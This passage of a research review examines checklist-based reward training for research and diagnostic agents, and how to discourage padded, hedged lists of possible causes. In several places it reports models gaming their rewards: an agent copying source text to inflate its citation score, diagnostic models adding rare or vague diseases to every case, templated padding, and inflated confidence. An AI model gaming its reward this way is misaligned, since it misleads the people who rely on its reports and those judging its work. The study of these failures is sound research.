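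The judge's rule is much better suited to research reports, because it penalizes a hedge only when the evidence is clear. For the outage, a judge could mark "the certificate may have expired" as an error if the log records the expiry, and accept it if the log is missing. But a report's judge would need the source documents, and perhaps its own searches, to check whether the doubt was justified, whereas a caption's judge needs only the image.

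Even then, some guesses would pass. If no document mentions the cables, the evidence about a cut cable is unclear, and the judge would accept the hedge. The rule penalizes hedging on questions the evidence has settled, but doesn't limit how many unsettled possibilities a report may list.

### Adding criteria against excess

A developer can also keep the coverage reward and change the checklist, most simply by adding the same criterion against excess to every checklist. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, which introduces Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). Their universal criterion requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.

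RLCF raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 6 points on InFoBench and 4 points on FollowBench, two tests of instruction following. Those gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the universal criterion contributed. The criterion mainly targets padding. A hedged guess about the cause of an outage is on topic, so the judge has to decide whether twelve such guesses are excessive.

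A universal criterion's weight also limits how well it can discourage excessive listing. Suppose the outage checklist has its four causes and a universal criterion, all with equal weight. A report that names the four most likely causes matches three on average and meets the universal criterion, for an expected reward of 4/5. A report that names all twelve matches four but fails the universal criterion, which also gives 4/5. The two rewards are equal only if the judge always detects the excess. If it does so half the time, the long report's expected reward is 0.90. As with the general criteria that Ryu and colleagues tested, further guesses don't lower the reward once the report has failed the criterion.

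A developer can write new criteria when faults appear, instead of fixing the criteria in advance. OnlineRubrics, from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025), compares responses from the model in training with responses from a reference model. A language model describes the important differences and turns them into criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over training on fixed checklists. The comparison could reveal that the trained model had begun to list guesses if the reference model hadn't. But the new criteria can just as easily reward extra content, and OnlineRubrics improved precision only slightly in tests by Ryu and colleagues.

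Shao and colleagues use a similar method to train DR Tulu, the most relevant case here because it is a research agent. At each training step, a language model reads a group of reports on the same question, together with the searches behind them. It writes positive criteria for strengths or new knowledge that the checklist lacks, and negative criteria for faults, including attempts to exploit the reward. In one of their examples, the agent copied passages word for word from its sources to improve its citation score, which a negative criterion can penalize.

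Removing the criteria written during training lowered the average score on three report benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. The comparison removed positive and negative criteria together, so it doesn't show the effect of the negative ones alone.

In principle, this method could penalize hedged enumeration. If a report listed twelve unranked causes, the model that writes the criteria could add "Lists possible causes without indicating which the evidence supports" as a fault. But the positive criteria can turn one report's lucky discovery into a new requirement, which rewards agents for mentioning more. The method also keeps only a limited number of criteria, choosing those on which the reports in a group differ most. If every report lists guesses, they all fail the criterion against guessing, so the method discards it. The method can therefore discourage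 such lists only while some reports avoid them.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random selection of them at each training step. It usually drops 30% to 50% of a checklist and always keeps at least three criteria. All the reports in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The idea comes from neural network dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't depend too much on any one part.

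Removing criteria is meant to discourage shortcuts that work on every question. For example, a model might open each answer with a neat bulleted summary because many checklists contain the criterion "well-organized". If that criterion is often missing, the habit earns the reward less reliably. A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate doesn't keep rewarding the habit.

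The researchers measured the effect by having a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers on separate benchmarks. Averaged over the later part of training, dropout raised the judge's scores by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and up to 7 on ResearchQA. On ResearchQA, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest model. The stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

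Dropout mainly remedies templates and padding. Without it, the late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit. Dropout works less well against a list of specific guesses, because such a list doesn't depend on any particular criterion. If the outage checklist loses one of its four causes at random, the report with all twelve candidates still matches the remaining three and scores 1.00, and the report with the four likeliest still averages 0.75.

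Dropout may even slightly favor the long list. *Rubric Dropout* shows mathematically that dropout adds the most randomness when a response's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, and the least when the response does a little better on many criteria. A broad list of guesses can have this second kind of advantage. This remains a prediction, because the published measurements don't include a count of guesses or hedges.

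### Scoring criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the verdicts combine into a score. Its method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. For medical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. The judge gives one verdict per group, and a group earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it.

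Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. Even before any training, adding a needless high-risk test to a medical answer lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points but left the ordinary reward almost unchanged.

How much grouping reduces the reward for a bare guess depends on the other criteria in the group. Suppose one group requires a report to name the expired certificate, explain how it stopped payments and cite the log entry that shows it. Under the ordinary sum, naming the certificate earns a third of the group's weight. Under ProRubric, it earns nothing unless the report also meets the other two criteria. If the agent has a 10% chance of meeting both, naming the certificate earns a tenth of the group's weight on average.

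A group made up only of mentions would have the opposite effect. If it required a report to name all four causes of the outage, the list of twelve would always earn the full weight, while the report listing the four most likely causes would earn nothing unless all four were right. Missing one cause would lose a report much more credit than under the ordinary sum, so the incentive to list everything would also be much larger. Grouping discourages hedged enumeration only when each group requires both the name of a finding and evidence or an explanation for it.

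In medicine, training with ProRubric instead of the ordinary sum raised the smaller model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and its coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. For a model twice the size, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 29.5 to 45.8. When trained without the failure clauses, the smaller model still scored 34.5 on those criteria, so most of its gain came from no longer adding up separate criteria.

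The smaller model still scored below the 54.1 it had before any training. The reward adds up the groups, so the model can still gain by writing more. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. A failure clause could in principle forbid long lists of unsupported possibilities, but the experiments didn't test such a clause.

ProRubric also scored slightly below the ordinary sum on the scholarly questions of ResearchQA, with 61.1 versus 62.9 for the smaller model and 64.9 versus 65.8 for the larger. The researchers attribute this to users wanting broad answers to such questions.

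## When a list of uncertain candidates is the right answer

The remedies so far push a model to name fewer candidates, but some questions call for a list. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) describes a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen, which could be caused by appendicitis or a kidney stone. Doctors call a list of possible causes like this a differential diagnosis. It is useful because a doctor who can't yet tell which cause is right can use it to choose the next tests, such as a blood count and a urine test.

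Engineers are in a similar position in the first hours of an outage, and an agent that settles on one explanation too early can mislead them. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of software failures, reports that agents often blamed the first anomaly they found. In one scenario, neither of the two agents tested inspected the faulty component. In another, an agent repeatedly listed the real cause as a candidate, a command that sets a password, but then blamed a memory problem. A report that listed both possible causes would have been more useful.

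A search for every relevant study is a third case. Missing a drug trial can change a review's conclusion, whereas a reviewer can usually discard an irrelevant trial after reading its abstract.

As with the tram causes that no data could separate, an honest writer has to hedge when the evidence leaves two diagnoses open.

### What an extra candidate costs the reader

Every extra candidate takes time to check and makes the likely ones harder to find. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited AI search tools and research agents and similarly found that longer source lists didn't guarantee better-supported answers and left users with "search fatigue". In medicine, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, observed that models with broad lists of diagnoses tended to request redundant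 examinations to check each one.

A false lead can also make people fix the wrong thing. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traffic surge that exhausts a database's memory. The memory error looks like the cause, so engineers might restart the database without addressing the traffic problem.

The harm a false lead does depends on how hard it is to check. On ITBench, a benchmark for diagnosing IT failures, Gemini 3 Flash found the right cause in at least one of several runs for 89% of scenarios, but it did so in most runs for only 74%. If checks were easy, an engineer could collect the answers from all the runs and try each one. But Jha and colleagues point out that checking a suspected cause can mean changing a live system, which is risky, so a list that contains the right answer somewhere is much less useful.

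The paper's main comparison therefore uses F1, which rewards hits and penalizes false leads. The paper's own agent looks for the smallest set of faults that explains every alert, and revises earlier conclusions when new evidence contradicts them. Across repeated runs, its F1 was on average seven times that of standard agents.

### Setting the price of a miss

A developer who can estimate these costs can work out how likely a candidate must be to deserve a place on the list. Suppose missing a real cause costs $m$ and listing a wrong one costs $f$. Listing a candidate with a chance $p$ of being right saves $pm$ on average and costs $(1-p)f$, so it is worthwhile if

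$$p > \frac{f}{m+f}$$

A fine of $c = f/m$ produces this cut-off if a correct candidate earns 1 point. Suppose each missed cause prolongs the payment outage by two hours, and an engineer needs 10 minutes to rule out a wrong one. The fine should then be 10/120, or 0.083, which puts the cut-off at 0.077. The eight long shots each have a 0.125 chance of being correct, so they all belong in the report, and listing one saves about 6 minutes on average. If ruling out a wrong cause takes 30 minutes, the cut-off rises to 0.20, and listing a long shot wastes about 11 minutes on average.

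Choosing beta this way is harder because the cut-off under an F-score also depends on the quality of the rest of the report. For a cut-off of 0.077, the developer would need a beta of about 3.0 if the report scores 0.75, but 2.3 if it scores 0.50. A fine works better when the developer knows how bad a wrong candidate is relative to a missed correct one, provided the judge also applies the fine to hedged claims.

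The right penalty for a wrong candidate depends on the situation. During the outage, engineers may want to see every plausible cause, but a report written a month later should say which ones the evidence supports. Missing some candidates also does more harm than missing others. A doctor might want the list to include a heart attack at a probability of 1%, but not a pulled muscle at the same probability. If every wrong candidate carries the same penalty, the developer would have to give dangerous diagnoses a larger reward for a match.

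### A main answer with ranked alternatives

A report can commit to an answer and still list alternatives by naming one main candidate and ranking the others below it. The grader can then score the two parts separately. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) first marks the main diagnosis right or wrong. If it is wrong, the grader looks for the correct diagnosis among the alternatives and records its position, down to fifth place. A correct alternative doesn't change the mark for the main diagnosis. The grader also marks a vague answer wrong, such as "uveitis" (inflammation inside the eye) when the correct diagnosis is a specific kind of uveitis.

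*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) similarly reports how often an agent's first hypothesis about a cloud failure was right and how often one of its first three was. A hypothesis counts as right only if it names both the location and the type of the fault.

A ranked list also saves the reader work, because someone who finds the cause in second place needn't check the third. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such lists for failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several agents investigate a failure separately, using different methods. If the person who reported it guessed at a cause, only one agent sees the guess, so that it can't mislead the others. A separate model then rates the hypotheses, rather than the agents themselves, because language models' stated confidence is often unreliable. Hypotheses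 that several agents reached independently rank higher.

On 12 past incidents, the faulty file was among the system's top three hypotheses in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, and the single agent's was $0.94. The explanations were harder to judge. One expert accepted a top-three explanation in 9 cases and the other in 4, so a reward based on such judgments would be noisy.

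Hua and colleagues built ranking into the training reward. If the correct diagnosis is in position $i$ on a list of $n$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it is zero if the correct diagnosis is missing. The setting $\tau$ controls how quickly credit falls with rank. With $\tau$ at 1.5 and three diagnoses, the reward is 0.56 if the first is correct, 0.29 if the second is and 0.15 if the third is. A longer list also lowers the reward for every position. They used a $\tau$ of 0.8 for the first list, when the model had little information, and 1.5 for the final diagnosis, after test results had arrived.

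A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 959 pathology cases and tested on 386 others. The reward in the first row of the table is 1 for any match, which makes it a coverage reward with a single required item.

| Reward | Correct diagnosis on first list | Final diagnosis correct | Diagnoses on first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any match | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| Ranked, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
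| Ranked, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| Ranked, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

With the last reward, the model listed about two fewer diagnoses than with the coverage reward but included the correct one at least as often. Its final diagnosis was also right more often. Using 1.5 from the start shortened the lists too, but the model missed more correct diagnoses.

The formula favors shorter lists than these results suggest. Its expected value is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, so adding a less likely candidate lowers it. If the top diagnosis has a 50% chance of being correct and the next has a 30% chance, naming only the first gives an average reward of 0.50, while naming both gives 0.46 with $\tau$ at 0.8 and 0.43 with $\tau$ at 1.5. A model that fully maximized this reward would give a single diagnosis. The trained model still listed seven,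 probably because its instructions asked for all possible diagnoses.

Hua and colleagues also saw models exploit the reward by adding rare diseases to every case, which is close to hedged enumeration. Some diagnoses were vague enough to match many diseases. The researchers added a penalty of 0.3 for contradictions and factual errors, such as a diagnosis impossible for the patient's sex. They also compared each diagnosis with the alternatives that doctors had considered and rejected in the original case, and treated it as too vague to count if it matched most of them.

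### A probability for each candidate

Giving each candidate a probability shows whether the second is almost as likely as the first or very unlikely, which a ranking alone doesn't show. A grader can score each probability by its squared error, often called the Brier score. This is $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the probability the report gives the candidate and $y$ is 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong.

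If leaving a candidate out counts as giving it a probability of 0, the error for an omitted candidate is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is simply $y$. The gain from listing it is the reduction in error:

$$y - (q-y)^2$$

This equals $2q - q^2$ if the candidate is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is $p$, the average gain is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2qp - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

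The last form shows that the gain peaks at $p^2$ when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its honest probability. The table applies this to the outage.

| Candidate | True chance | Stated probability | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the top two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Each of the next two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Each long shot | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| One long shot, overstated | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
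| One long shot, stated as fact | 0.125 | 1 | −0.75 |

The eight long shots together add 0.125, or about 5% of the total for an honest list of all twelve, compared with 25% under the coverage reward. Claiming a probability of 0.5 for one of them loses as much as all eight would earn if the report stated them honestly. The agent also can't raise its score by stating its guesses as facts, which was the best response to a penalty on hedging words.

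But $p^2$ is never negative, so each candidate listed with an honest probability still raises the score a little on average, however unlikely it is. The squared error measures whether the probabilities are right but doesn't account for the reader's time, so the developer must add a separate penalty for that. With a penalty of $t$ per candidate, listing one raises the average score only if $p^2 > t$. A penalty of 0.02 sets the cut-off at about 0.14, which removes the unlikely candidates. A penalty of about 0.006 would match the earlier cut-off of 0.077, which assumed that a wrong cause took 10 minutes to rule out.

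As with precision, the developer must choose whether the grader checks candidates against the checklist or against evidence. A grader that uses evidence can't score questions that the evidence doesn't settle.

GRPO can distort this reward too, as it does fines and F-scores. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of being correct, and two reports differ only in the probability they give it, 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other. The report with 0.9 scores better 60% of the time, and its larger losses the other 40% of the time count no more than its wins, so training favours the overstated probability. A developer can prevent this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

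### Training models to state their confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on how confident the model is. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect overconfidence after training on such a reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces a reward, RLCR, that subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence from the reward for a correct answer. For a single answer, RLCR equals the gain derived above.

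Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to lists. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a medical data set in which several diagnoses can be correct. The model had to give three different diagnoses, each with a probability. On average, 0.77 of the three were correct, compared with 0.65 when they sampled three separate answers from a model trained with RLCR to give one. For the top diagnosis, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to list three diagnoses without the squared-error term.

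The top diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. This is another reason to grade the main answer separately.

The method worked less well when trivia questions had one right answer and some of the evidence was removed. The model tended to give its three answers probabilities that added up to 1, although the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. It didn't learn to leave some probability for "none of these." A research agent could make the same mistake if it never found the real cause of an outage.

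Puri and colleagues fixed the list at three answers. If their model had been free to choose the length, it could have gained by adding answers, because the reward gives a full point for each correct answer but averages the squared errors over the list. With three answers, a long shot given an honest probability would earn about 0.09, almost six times what it earned in the earlier derivation.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied search agents in *DualStake*, though on questions with short answers. They asked the agent for its confidence after each search and again after it answered. Its confidence after the last search was better calibrated than its confidence after answering. They then trained both confidence reports with a reward that works like a bet. The agent gains its stated confidence if the answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The reward treats confidence below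 0.1 as 0.1 and confidence above 0.9 as 0.9, because bets without these limits pushed the agent toward extreme confidence and made training unstable.

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter agent | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.0% | 0.518 |
| RLCR | 36.7% | 0.188 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 |

These are averages over eight sets of questions. Both methods greatly reduced overconfidence without making the answers noticeably less accurate. The difference between them is small, but the squared error has an important advantage for a list of candidates. The expected value of the bet is $(2p-1)$ times the stated confidence, so the agent does best by claiming 0.9 for anything more likely than not and 0.1 for anything less likely. A cause with a 40% chance and one with a 5% chance would both get 0.1, although a reader would want to check the more likely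 one much sooner.

Research reports need a separate confidence for each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to divide a long answer into claims and state its confidence in each. Training first aligns the stated confidence with whether the claims are correct, then improves the accuracy of the claims. The trained model can then leave out low-confidence claims. On biographies, claim accuracy was up to 39.9% higher than with other training methods, and the answers still covered as many of the facts.

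Stating a probability for each candidate also lets readers choose their own cut-off. A reward with a fixed penalty sets during training how unlikely a candidate must be before the model drops it. With stated probabilities, an engineer in the middle of an outage can look at everything above 5%, and a manager reading the same report later can ignore everything below 50%.

### A checklist that rewarded careful hedging

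A checklist can reward hedging without probabilities if its criteria specify what the hedge has to explain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical conversations, using checklists with both positive and negative points. In one test case, a user asked for a definitive statement about saffron tea as a treatment for mild depression. The checklist included these criteria:

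| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the tea is as effective as other antidepressants | −10 |
| Explains that it may support mood but is not enough as the only treatment | +8 |
| Discusses the trial evidence and preserves the uncertainty about its effects | +7 |
| Recommends consulting a health professional first | +6 |

The trained model met all three positive criteria and avoided the false comparison, while the base model made the comparison and met none of the criteria. Writing that saffron "may help" wouldn't have been enough, because the criteria also require stating what the trials found and what the tea can't do. The penalty for overclaiming keeps the model from scoring higher by dropping the hedge.

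The model also improved beyond this case. On the questions about uncertainty in HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, its score rose from 12.2 to 32.2 after training on about 2,000 conversations. Its overall accuracy score rose from 24.1 to 31.8.

But the same training encouraged hedging that was less useful. The score for communication quality fell from 57.5 to 45.3, and the average response during training grew from about 560 tokens to 2,288. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the many negative criteria about safety, which led the model to write longer answers with "defensive hedging". They suggest adding criteria that penalize wordiness.
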